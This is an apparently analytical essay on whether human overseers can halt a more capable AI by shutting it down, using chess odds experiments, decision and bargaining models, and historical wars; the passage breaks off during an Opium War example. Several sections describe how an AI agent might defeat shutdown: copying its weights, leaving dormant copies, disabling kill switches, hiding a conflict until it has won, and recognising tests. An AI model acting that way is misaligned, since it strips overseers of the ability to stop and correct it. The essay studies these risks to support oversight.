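# Shutdown as the Weaker Side's Winning Move: Can Less Capable Overseers Stop More Capable AI by Ending the Contest?

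## The idea of ending a contest instead of winning it

A novice cannot beat Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human player, but can close the program before being checkmated. An action that ends a contest instead of trying to win it is an exit move, or exit. Mathematicians and computer scientists have wondered since the early 1950s whether people would still have such a move against machines more capable than themselves. Today the question concerns overseers, the people or bodies responsible for an AI system and entitled to stop it. They might cut its electricity, deny it the chips it runs on, or withdraw it from use. If those moves work, overseers can avoid losing to a more capable system without outthinking it.

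The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated that a player rated about 1100 on the Elo scale has roughly a one in a million chance of beating Stockfish, probably less. The Elo scale converts differences in rating into expected results. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a million to one corresponds to a gap of some 2,400 points. Practice narrows a gap like that slowly if at all, and removing some of the engine's pieces before the game narrows it faster. Quitting the program makes the gap irrelevant, because it works the same way for a beginner as for a world champion.

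Skill at chess is the ability to choose good legal moves. Whether the game continues depends on other things, such as who owns the computer, who can reach the plug and who the rules allow to stop the clocks. A tournament arbiter with a mediocre rating can halt a game between two grandmasters, and their skill at chess doesn't let them prevent it. So the fact that a machine outplays us doesn't by itself show that we couldn't stop it.

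The comparison with chess can mislead because some AI systems can do more than make moves in a game. Stockfish takes in a position and outputs a move, and no legal move copies the program to a second computer or hides the close button. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, defines an agent as "an entity that perceives and acts", which is broad enough to include a thermostat, and sees the trouble as beginning when AI systems leave "artificially defined environments such as the simulated chessboard". Outside such environments, a system can act on its off switch and the people near it. Some programs can also send messages, rent servers and copy files. The claim that a capable system would use these abilities to resist shutdown needs a separate argument, which may exist for some machines.

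### Where the idea comes from

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) raised the possibility of cutting a machine's power in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He reasoned that if a machine could think at all, it might think better than people do. People might keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but even so "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He mentioned the power switch only in passing, to say that it would not spare human pride, and did not examine whether it would work or how anyone would recognise a strategic moment. He thought the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", and in another talk from about the same time he expected machines eventually to take control. It would therefore be a mistake to cite him for the view that being able to cut the power is enough to keep machines under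 control.

Long after the remark was made, Russell (2017) quoted it in *Stuart Russell Workshop*, a set of slides, immediately before a slide on the off-switch and the incentive for a robot with a fixed objective to disable it.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses the practical difficulty of turning a machine off in time. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, rejected the assumption that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. His main reason was speed. Machines already did some tasks far faster than people, so people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished. Similarly, a driver who reacts too late hits the wall even if the brakes are good. When a machine processes data faster than people can, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

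Overseers may have a working switch but lack the information they need to know when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to locomotor ataxia, in which the patient's muscles may be sound but send back no information about their position, so the patient cannot stand. His other examples fail at different points. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, the boy can see the water rising, but if he had to look up the charm that stops the broom in his master's library, he might drown first. A bottle factory isn't intelligent or fast and doesn't resist being stopped, but an owner who runs it at maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

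Wiener also argued that people who start a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere" had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Conversely, overseers who can reliably stop a machine in time have some room for error in describing its task.

### What it takes to stop an AI model

Cutting the power to a 1950s computer also stopped the program running on it. A present-day AI model can survive the shutdown of the machine running it. The model is a network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The trained model is stored as a file of these weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto specialised chips, usually in a data centre, a building that houses many servers and their power, cooling and network links. Many copies can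 run at once from the same file, in several data centres and countries.

An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to act, for example by running programs or making payments, with limited human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats these direct effects on other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. How many ways an agent has to act outside the contest depends on its surroundings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes an agent's access, such as an internet connection, from its permissions, such as authority to execute code or open accounts. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to set up new computing resources or carry off model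 weights, which a customer service chatbot lacks.

Stopping a model means stopping particular copies on particular machines. Cutting the power to a server halts the computation, but the weights remain on disk and will load again once the power returns. Cutting the network connection isolates the copy but leaves it running. Deleting the file removes the model only if nobody kept another copy. A kill switch is any prepared technical or legal means of stopping an AI system quickly. In Peter Hall's September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, described a local kill switch as technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and a global one as almost impossible.

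Unplugging an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Its payments have gone through, its emails have arrived, and a program it started on someone else's server is still running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore sets a high bar for what it calls interruptibility. Operators must be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. Reversal is the hardest of these to guarantee, because an operator can restore a deleted file from a backup but no one can make a published secret private again.

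Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) bases an emergency plan on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. If recovery is extremely costly, governments can still respond, for example by shutting down networks or power. If it is impossible, they have no response left, and only earlier preparation could have helped. Ending the contest is therefore useful only while recovery is still possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems lacked the capabilities for such scenarios. It also recorded that the time agents could work alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the judgement was already becoming outdated when the report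 was published.

### Five conditions for a working exit

The novice can end the game because the circumstances make it easy. Only one copy of Stockfish is running, and closing it takes a second. The program can't disable the close button or otherwise prevent the exit. The board is in plain view, although a real beginner may not see the checkmate until it happens. The novice also loses nothing by abandoning the game.

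Against an AI agent, overseers have to work for each of these conveniences. The exit must reach every running copy. It must act faster than the opponent can respond, and it must be triggered by a signal that someone notices in time. The losses from using it must be small enough that someone will use it, and it must survive the opponent's attempts to remove it. The following sections test these five conditions in turn. All five must hold at once, and if each held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, that would happen about 59 per cent of the time. In practice they are not independent, because an agent that had secretly copied itself would have defeated both the reach of the exit and the signal for it.

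The chess comparison hides the condition of reach more than any other. The essay *Stopping Superintelligence* treats reach as a problem of identity, because someone has to specify what counts as the machine before anyone can switch it off. If the machine has built other machines or contracted out its work to other agents, the work may continue after the original stops. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, since anyone can download their weights and nobody can recall them afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A shutdown that depends on finding every copy of such a model looks hopeless, so overseers would have to act on something that all the copies need. Gruetzemacher lists five such dependencies for a system operating worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots.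 He also warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart when the emergency measures end.

Gruetzemacher allows that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, such as a runaway spiral of interactions among many AI systems, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers modelled on stock-market trading halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. For a deliberate adversary, he recommends graduated steps that people authorise one by one. There are good reasons to want human authority over drastic measures, but this arrangement uses the slower procedure against the opponent most able to exploit a delay.

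The signal has to come from outside the system that the overseers may need to stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends monitoring that runs independently of an agent and does not rely on the agent's own reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests before release give less assurance than they once did. Even with a good monitor, people must still use judgement. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that people would have to decide when to shut a system down, perhaps before they had all the information.

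The people in charge would also have to be willing to order a shutdown. Vermeer told Hall that incentives run against using a kill switch even in simple cases where building one is trivial, because a shutdown hurts competitiveness and disrupts operations. The harm grows with the number of systems shut down. Unplugging one server inconveniences its users, while Gruetzemacher expects that losing a society's digital infrastructure could set off a supply chain catastrophe. Automating shutdowns makes them faster, but every false alarm would then do harm. Gruetzemacher proposes preparing food, medicine and power supplies to withstand a shutdown, so that the people in charge become more willing to order one.

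An exit may not survive against an intelligent machine. In a comparison with slavery, Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Regulators have so far dealt with the problem by specifying where the switch should sit. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a stop button or something similar, and Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends running kill switches in a separate layer that the agent cannot touch. These measures make sense against an agent that malfunctions, but they don't show that the switch would hold against a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its overseers do not share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which collects these rules, states that its controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning,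 and not those that pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as their engineers built them.

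## What an exit is worth to the weaker side

Suppose an overseer and a stronger opponent take turns in a contest. On each of its turns, the overseer can either make a move or stop the contest and lose a fixed amount, c. It loses a larger amount, L, if it is defeated, and nothing if the contest ends any other way. Under these rules, the overseer never has to lose more than c, however skilled the opponent is.

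The overseer can limit the loss to c by stopping on the first turn, before the opponent plays. But an overseer who always did this would never get any use out of an AI system. An overseer who plays on can still limit the loss to c, which we can prove by working backwards from the last turn. On that turn the overseer can stop, so the loss from there is at most c. On the turn before, the overseer can make a move instead. Whatever the opponent replies, either the contest ends harmlessly or the overseer reaches the last turn, where the loss is at most c. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

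The proof does not depend on the opponent's skill, but it assumes that the exit always works, that it is available on every turn, and that the opponent has no move in between that could cause defeat or block the exit. Chess violates the last assumption because checkmate comes on the opponent's move, so a novice who plans to close the program before losing must see the mate coming at least one move ahead. The proof also treats c as fixed, but stopping a system may become more disruptive each month as people come to depend on it.

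The exit's value depends on how badly the overseer would do without it. If p is the chance of defeat when play continues, the expected loss from playing on is p × L. With L = 100 and c = 10, an overseer with a 30 per cent chance of defeat expects to lose 30 by playing on, and a sure exit reduces that loss to 10, a difference of 20. For an overseer who is certain to lose, the difference is 90. A better opponent therefore makes a reliable exit more valuable, as long as the opponent's skill doesn't also make the exit less reliable.

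### When the exit might fail

Let q be the chance that the exit works. Suppose that a failed exit means defeat, and that the overseer pays c either way. Trying the exit then costs c + (1 − q) × L on average, against p × L for playing on. Trying it is better when

c < (p + q − 1) × L

The weaker side avoids defeat with probability 1 − p if it plays on and q if it tries the exit. The exit is worth trying if q exceeds 1 − p by more than c/L, which is ten percentage points in the example.

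When p = 0.3, playing on has an expected loss of 30. An exit that works nine times in ten has an expected loss of 20 (10 for using it and 10 for the risk that it fails), so the overseer should exit. An exit that works only seven times in ten (q = 0.7) has an expected loss of 40, so the overseer should play on unless p is above 0.4. Even if using this exit carried no loss, the overseer would gain nothing from it at p = 0.3, because it would fail as often as the contest ends in defeat. An overseer facing certain defeat should try any exit with a better than one in ten chance of working.

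These thresholds depend heavily on what follows a failed attempt. If failure only returns the overseer to the contest, with the same 30 per cent chance of defeat as before, the average loss from trying the exit that works seven times in ten is 19, and it is clearly worth trying. It stops being worth trying once a failed attempt leads to defeat more than two times in three. Someone who pulls the wrong plug on a faulty program can try another, but an opponent that reacts to the attempt may prevent a second try.

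Waiting can be a mistake even if the chance of defeat isn't growing. Suppose the exit works nine times in ten today but will work only seven times in ten tomorrow, perhaps because the system will have spread to more machines. The minimum chance of defeat that justifies an exit then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. An overseer who puts the chance of defeat at 0.3 on both days should exit today. Tomorrow, playing on will be better than exiting, but both will be worse than exiting today.

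An overseer who could predict the opponent would know how long it was safe to wait. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) proves a result about this using the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but each player does best by stopping just before the other. A player who expects the other to stop next should therefore stop first. Applying this reasoning backward from the last turn gives the standard solution, which is to stop at once. In long centipede games, most people continue at first and earn more than they would by stopping immediately.

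Ismail lets the human read and copy the AI's program and assumes that the AI cannot predict the human. An AI that stopped immediately would do worse than ordinary people, so it has to continue at least some of the time. The human can then come out ahead by choosing the best moment to stop. Ismail accepts that the human may guess wrong without access to the program. Overseers can run copies of a model to see how it behaves, but this is weaker than the access Ismail assumes, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

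### Threatening to leave

People also use exits as threats, as when a worker mentions another job offer in the hope of a raise. Overseers might likewise hope that being able to shut a system down would get them better terms from the system or the company that runs it, without an actual shutdown. Economists who study bargaining have found that such threats work less often than one might expect.

A party's outside option is what it gets by leaving a bargain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys the standard theory, which starts with two players taking turns to propose how to divide a sum of 1. Each round of delay reduces the value of any deal to a fraction δ of what it was. If the player making an offer can expect to keep x, the other player will accept δx, because refusing would mean making the next offer and keeping x a round later, which is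 worth δx now. So x + δx = 1, and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the first player gets about 0.53 and the second about 0.47.

If the second player can refuse an offer and leave to collect 0.3 elsewhere, the offer stays at 0.47. The second player can get 0.47 by staying, so would never leave for 0.3, and the first player can work this out. One common method, based on a formula by the mathematician John Nash, would instead give the second player 0.65, because it gives each side what it would get without a deal (0.3 for the second player) plus half of what remains (half of 0.7). An outside option of 0.6 does change the deal, because the second player would leave for it. The second player then gets 0.6 and the first keeps 0.4.

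For overseers, the outside option is managing without the system. If they would be far worse off without it, the ability to shut it down only keeps their terms from becoming worse than having no system, and doesn't otherwise improve them.

The result changes if talks can collapse without anyone choosing to end them. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compared bargainers who settle because they are impatient with those who settle because negotiations might break down. In the second case, what each side would get after a breakdown affects the deal even if nobody would choose to leave for it. Suppose the players care only about average payoffs, and each refusal carries a small risk of a breakdown that would leave the second player with 0.3 and the first with nothing. The second player then gets close to 0.65. The 0.3 that was useless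 as a threat now helps the second player, because the first has more to fear from an accidental breakdown. A shutdown that might happen by accident could therefore influence a bargain even if nobody would believe a threat to order one.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, tested whether people bargain this way. They compared the prediction from building the outside option into Nash's formula with the prediction that the option matters only if its holder would otherwise take it. The second prediction performed well. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, ran a broader experiment that varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted,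 and players with one seemed to expect this. But when the theory predicted a difference between two set-ups, behaviour tended to differ in the predicted direction. The theory therefore seems better at predicting the direction of an outside option's effect than its size.

An outside option can even hurt its holder. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren describes a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the goods. A buyer who values them little can show it by responding slowly. If the seller can break off and sell on the open market, the buyer has less room to delay, so delay becomes a less reliable sign of a low valuation. Buyers who value the goods highly then no longer always accept the seller's offers immediately, and the seller earns less. The overseer in the stopping game still never has to lose more than c, but an opponent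 that knows about the exit may play differently, for instance by trying to disable the exit first.

A shutdown decides the outcome for both sides, unlike a seller walking away, which leaves the buyer free to shop elsewhere. It more closely resembles an option that *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds to the same bargaining game, which lets a player use legal, military or political power to impose a settlement at some loss. Others may still not believe a threat to use that power.

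Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), made this problem central to the study of bargaining. A threat is credible if its maker would still find it worth carrying out when the time came. Otherwise, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write, the opponent can dismiss it as "mere bombast". Suppose overseers with an exit that works nine times in ten threaten to shut a system down if it breaks a minor rule. The system breaks the rule, which raises the chance of defeat from 2 to 5 per cent. At the earlier values of L and c, the overseers' expected loss is 20 if they carry out the threat and 5 if they let the matter go. A system that could calculate these losses would expect them to let it go. The threat becomes credible only for conduct that raises the chance of defeat above 20 per cent.

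One remedy is commitment, which means irreversibly limiting one's own later choices. Overseers might hand the decision to an automatic device, so that a shutdown no longer depends on their willingness to go through with it. Schelling gave many examples of how hard such commitments are to make in practice. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein share his doubts, but add that commitments are overwhelmingly important where people can make them. The device that makes a threat credible would also carry it out after a false alarm, when the overseers would rather stop it. Commitments on both sides are riskier still. In a 1982 model by the economist Vincent Crawford, two bargainers commit themselves to demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. They sometimes fail to reach a deal, and increasing the loss from backing down doesn't necessarily make such failures rarer.

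The rules about when players can leave can also affect the outcome. In the bargaining game above, players can leave only after refusing an offer themselves, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. The economist Avner Shaked let players leave after the other side had refused. A player could then threaten to leave if its offer was refused, and the game had several possible outcomes, which differed in whether the opponent believed the threat. An actual exit doesn't have to be believed to work, so overseers who can stop a system and find it worth doing can stop it even if the system doubted that they would.

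### How much skill buys within a contest

All of these calculations use p, the weaker side's chance of defeat if play continues. A more skilled opponent raises p, and extra resources lower it. Chess players have long offset a difference in skill by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game, a practice called giving odds.

titotal played Stockfish at full strength with various pieces missing. The last column of the table combines the results with the formula above. It treats the win rate as the chance of avoiding defeat, and keeps the cost of exiting at a tenth of the cost of losing.

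| Pieces removed | Results | Approximate win rate | An exit is better if it works more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 loss in 10 games | 90% | (never better) |
| Two bishops | Wins and losses alternated | 50% | 60% of the time |
| Rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | 2% | 12% of the time |

With queen odds, titotal won by avoiding serious blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Each exchange made the extra queen a larger share of what was left on the board and left Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less, because a rook starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. By then Stockfish had generally won back most of the difference. titotal also tried a few games with Stockfish missing a knight, and lost them all.

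The weaker side needs some skill to use extra material. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. He estimated about 600 points for a player rated about 1800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to their father, a strong player, even when he played without a queen.

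Stockfish may also have been an easy opponent in these games, because its designers built it for play with a full set of pieces. Several people working independently of the regular project have adapted another superhuman engine, Leela Chess Zero, for giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the first queen-odds version at about 1800 in rapid games on Lichess, a chess website. titotal's rating there was 1600, and a player rated 200 points lower than an opponent can expect to score about 25%. So titotal, an amateur who could beat Stockfish nine times in ten with an extra queen, would probably have lost a match to this version of Leela with the same advantage.

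The odds versions have become much stronger since then. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, described a tournament held on 29 November 2025. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. The engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. It played 31 games without one of its rooks, against opponents with an average rating of 2166, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's choices. No player won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some lost with more than 90.

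Grandmasters have done little better at faster speeds. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reported three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which Leela had no queen, but lost 14 to 2 when it lacked a knight and 9.5 to 4.5 when it lacked a rook. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14.

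More thinking time helps the human side a lot. Leela, playing without a rook, performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, but at about 2320 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess an international master rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster would break even at knight odds. If something similar holds outside chess, overseers who have to respond in seconds would need a much larger advantage than those who have days.

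Some of these players also had a kind of exit. A chess game is drawn if the same position comes up three times, and Kaufman noticed that Leela generally allowed this while it was far behind. In Jerusalem the weaker players tended to take such draws, while the stronger ones played on for a win. But repeating a position usually requires both players to go along with it. The draw was available because the engine's settings let it accept one, and a programmer could change those settings.

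titotal's experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and thought it pointless to go into the details of such a fight because one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that an amateur can win with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, their advantage might be far larger than that, with the world's militaries on one side and an AI that still needed people for its electricity and servers on the other. titotal admits that nobody knows what would count as a queen in such a conflict, and that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

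titotal is right that the details of a handicap matter, since one handicap gave an amateur a 90 per cent win rate and another gave the same amateur 2 per cent. But the matches with Leela show how easily people overestimate a handicap. After two years, the odds versions of Leela Chess Zero were so strong that a human had to be close to international master strength just to break even in blitz against an engine with no queen. Kaufman doubts that anyone imagined this at the start. An advantage that looks overwhelming against the current opponent may not be enough against a later version.

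One reader of titotal's essay objected to the assumption that people would discover a rogue AI early. The reader argued that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligent system would not reveal the conflict until it had made sure of winning. Chess cannot settle this, because both players see the whole board and know that they are playing. The replies to the essay also include a comparison with strategy games, where people reliably beat the computer player even though it often gets extra resources at the higher difficulty levels.

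titotal's most persuasive example has little to do with extra pieces. It is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm", but a missile that destroys the servers ends the contest, so it is an exit. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the attackers know where all the servers are and strike in time, which is a question about q. Concealment is a problem for p as well, since overseers can act only on their own estimate of the danger. Suppose that the real chance of defeat is 60 per cent and they believe it is 5. Even with an exit that works nine times in ten they will play on, because exiting costs 20 on average and they expect to lose only 5 by continuing. Their actual expected loss is 60.

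## Wars that a weaker side ended

Wars provide the fullest record of what happens when a weaker side tries to avoid defeat by a stronger one. Political scientists have mostly used this record to explain why large states lose to small opponents, but it also shows who ended each war and how.

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) starts from a puzzle about Indochina. France had ruled it for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 France had sent nearly 200,000 troops, yet it conceded defeat to the Vietminh, a communist-led independence movement. The battle that broke France's will, at Dien Bien Phu, involved only 3 per cent of its forces in Indochina, so France had not run out of soldiers.

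Mack's explanation was that the two sides had different amounts at stake. The Vietminh couldn't invade France, so the war was total for them and limited for the French. A limited war competes for money and conscripts with everything else citizens want, and the longer it goes without a victory, the stronger its critics at home become. Mack quoted Henry Kissinger's summary that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose." The weaker side can therefore succeed without winning battles, as long as it stays undefeated and the war keeps using up the stronger side's money and soldiers.

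Dictatorships can tire in this way too. Mack pointed to Portugal, then a dictatorship, whose ruling elite disagreed about whether the wars to keep its African colonies were worth the expense. Army officers overthrew the government in spring 1974, soon after he finished the article, and the colonies became independent.

### How often the weaker side avoids defeat

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), Ivan Arreguín-Toft tested a rival explanation on wars since 1800. He measured a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. If that side still had at least five times the other's power, he counted the war as asymmetric. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and about 2.5 million troops, against 19 million and 256,000 for North Vietnam. Even after halving, the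 American figure was about fifty times North Vietnam's.

Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title covers 200 wars up to 2003. The weaker side won 28.5 per cent of them, and its share of victories rose in every half-century.

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

The 2001 article counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, so a win for the weaker side may mean only that it had not yet lost. An overseer would be content with a stalemate, but perhaps not with an unfinished war.

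Mack's theory does not easily explain why weaker sides have won more often over time. If a wide gap in power always leaves the stronger side with less at stake, strong states should have lost about as often in 1830 as in 1970. Arreguín-Toft proposed that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies combine. A side using a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while a side using an indirect one tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or, if it is the stronger side, through systematic violence against civilians. The stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 per cent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars of the second kind also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average against 2.69, and he thought the delay hurt the stronger side because a public that expects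 a quick victory over a weak enemy loses patience.

The 63 per cent rests on few cases. The list printed with the article contains 22 wars with opposite approaches, and the weaker side won 14 of them. Strategy also leaves much of the trend unexplained. Among wars with matching approaches, the weaker side won 2 of 30 before 1850 and 12 of 30 from 1950 onwards, so something else must have changed in its favour. Some classifications are debatable too. Arreguín-Toft treats Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches in his text but lists it as one with matching approaches. Reclassifying it would change the total only to 15 wins out of 23, but it is the case he examines most closely.

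Paul MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejected the usual explanations of the trend, which are based on how governments organise their forces against rebels or on how deadly or determined the rebels are. He looked instead to colonial rule for the origins of the failures.

The measure of power is a more serious problem for this question. In *The power of nations*, Michael Beckley (2018) argued that common indicators such as gross domestic product and military spending exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries, because they don't subtract what a country spends on policing, protecting and serving its own people. He found that net measures better predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes. Multiplying population by troops has the same defect and also leaves out technology. As a result, Arreguín-Toft's list counts the Second Opium War of 1856–60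 as a victory by a weaker Britain and France over a stronger China. Japan's victory over China in 1895 and Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967 are on the list for the same reason.

By this measure, people would be the stronger side against almost any AI system, since an AI system has no population or soldiers. Some of the upsets in the table are therefore bad news for overseers, because a smaller but more capable side beat a larger one. The overall figure of 28.5 per cent mixes these upsets with wars like Algeria's, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that less capable people would avoid defeat.

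### Outlasting the stronger side

The Algerian war of independence began in 1954, when François Mitterrand, France's interior minister, declared that "the only negotiation is war". In 1957 French troops under General Massu used torture widely and destroyed the Algiers network of the National Liberation Front, the main rebel organisation. The rebels never regained the military initiative, and France eventually had 400,000 troops in Algeria. Yet France conceded independence in 1962, and a large majority of French voters approved.

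The rebels had denied France a stable occupation that it could sustain. This took them seven and a half years, and estimates of Algerian deaths range from around 300,000 to the Algerian government's figure of 1.5 million. According to Mack, French opinion turned mainly because of the growing burden on France itself. News of the torture that France had used to win the battle also turned opinion and contributed to its defeat.

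The United States also left Vietnam without having lost militarily. Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated the North by 1969, after its Tet Offensive failed in 1968. But Tet had shocked the American public, and Washington refused the army's request for another 200,000 men. The North then reduced its operations and waited. The last American combat troops left in 1973, eight years after the first arrived. In 1995 the Vietnamese government estimated that about 3 million Vietnamese had died, most of them civilians.

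In both wars the stronger side left. France and the United States could leave because their outside option, going home, was tolerable. The weaker side survived and made staying worse than leaving.

This strategy fails when the stronger side is willing to keep fighting. Britain fought the South African War of 1899–1902 against two small republics because its leaders believed that the empire depended on the sea route past the Cape. When the Boers, the republics' settlers of mainly Dutch descent, turned to guerrilla warfare, Britain moved civilians into concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, and went on to win the war. Russia spent nearly thirty years subduing the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus, whose fighters ambushed its columns and vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. The Russians eventually cut down so much of the forest that they could bring up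 heavy artillery, and resistance collapsed in 1859.

Overseers have less reason to hope that an AI system will give up. A misaligned agent has no voters, and it may have no home to withdraw to and no other goal competing for its resources. Mack's account of a divided and impatient government fits the overseers much better than it fits the AI. A company has to satisfy customers and investors, and a government has other problems, so a system that only needed to keep running might outlast both. The exception is a system that depends on an owner who can lose money or interest. Its opponents might persuade the owner to give it up, as the Algerian rebels persuaded France to leave Algeria.

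### Destroying what the stronger side needs

Other defenders have stopped an invasion by removing something the invader needed. In June 1672 Louis XIV of France invaded the Dutch Republic with well over 100,000 men, and his troops soon occupied Utrecht. The Dutch opened sluices and cut dikes to flood a belt of farmland across the approaches to Holland, their richest province. The water was too deep to march through and too shallow for most boats, and it hid the ditches underneath.

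The water took some weeks to rise, and the French might have got through in the meantime. A small party briefly entered Muiden, whose sluices protected Amsterdam, before Dutch troops secured the town. Some farmers tried to stop the flooding of their land, much of which stayed under water for more than a year. When the water froze in December, a French force set out across the ice towards The Hague. A thaw forced it to turn back, and it sacked two villages on the way. The French abandoned most of their conquests only from late 1673, after Spain and the Holy Roman Emperor had joined the Dutch side. The flood gave the republic more than a year to find allies, but it did not end the war.

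In 1812 the Russians denied Napoleon food, shelter and a decisive victory. He crossed the border on 24 June with about 450,000 men, who expected to take some of their food from the land they crossed. The Russian armies were much smaller and retreated, burning or removing stores as they went. By the time he fought them at Borodino in September, hunger, disease, desertion and the need to guard his supply lines had reduced his main force to about 130,000. A week later he entered Moscow, and fire destroyed most of the city within days. Historians dispute how much of the fire the Russians set deliberately, although the governor had sent the fire pumps away. Napoleon waited five weeks for a peace offer that never came, then marched back the way he had come. Only tens of thousands of the main army recrossed the border in December.

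The campaign lasted almost six months. Fire destroyed Smolensk and most of Moscow, and the army that pursued Napoleon lost more than half its men to cold, sickness and battle. Many Russians considered the retreat a disgrace. Barclay de Tolly, the general most closely identified with it, was replaced in overall command in August by Mikhail Kutuzov, who fought at Borodino and then also retreated.

Neither defence required the weaker side to outfight the invader. Skilled generalship could not get French troops across flooded polders or feed Napoleon's horses. Denial is therefore a better model than endurance for overseers facing a system that can outthink them. An AI system's equivalent supplies are electricity, chips and network connections, and a computer stops much sooner without power than an army does without food.

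Skill still helped the invaders somewhat. In the winter of 1794–95 another French army invaded the Dutch Republic, got past the water defences by crossing the frozen rivers and flooded land, and brought down the government. Good commanders look for such ways around an obstacle, and more capable ones would find more of them. Accounts of the water defences that mention only 1672 make them look much more reliable than they were.

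### When the stronger side goes around the exit

China had prohibited opium long before 1839, but British merchants kept smuggling it in from India. That March, an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, arrived in Canton with orders to end the trade. He confined the foreign merchants to their quarters, withdrew their Chinese servants and restricted their supplies until they agreed to surrender their stocks. By the end of June his men had destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium. These measures stopped the drug already in Canton quickly and with few resources.

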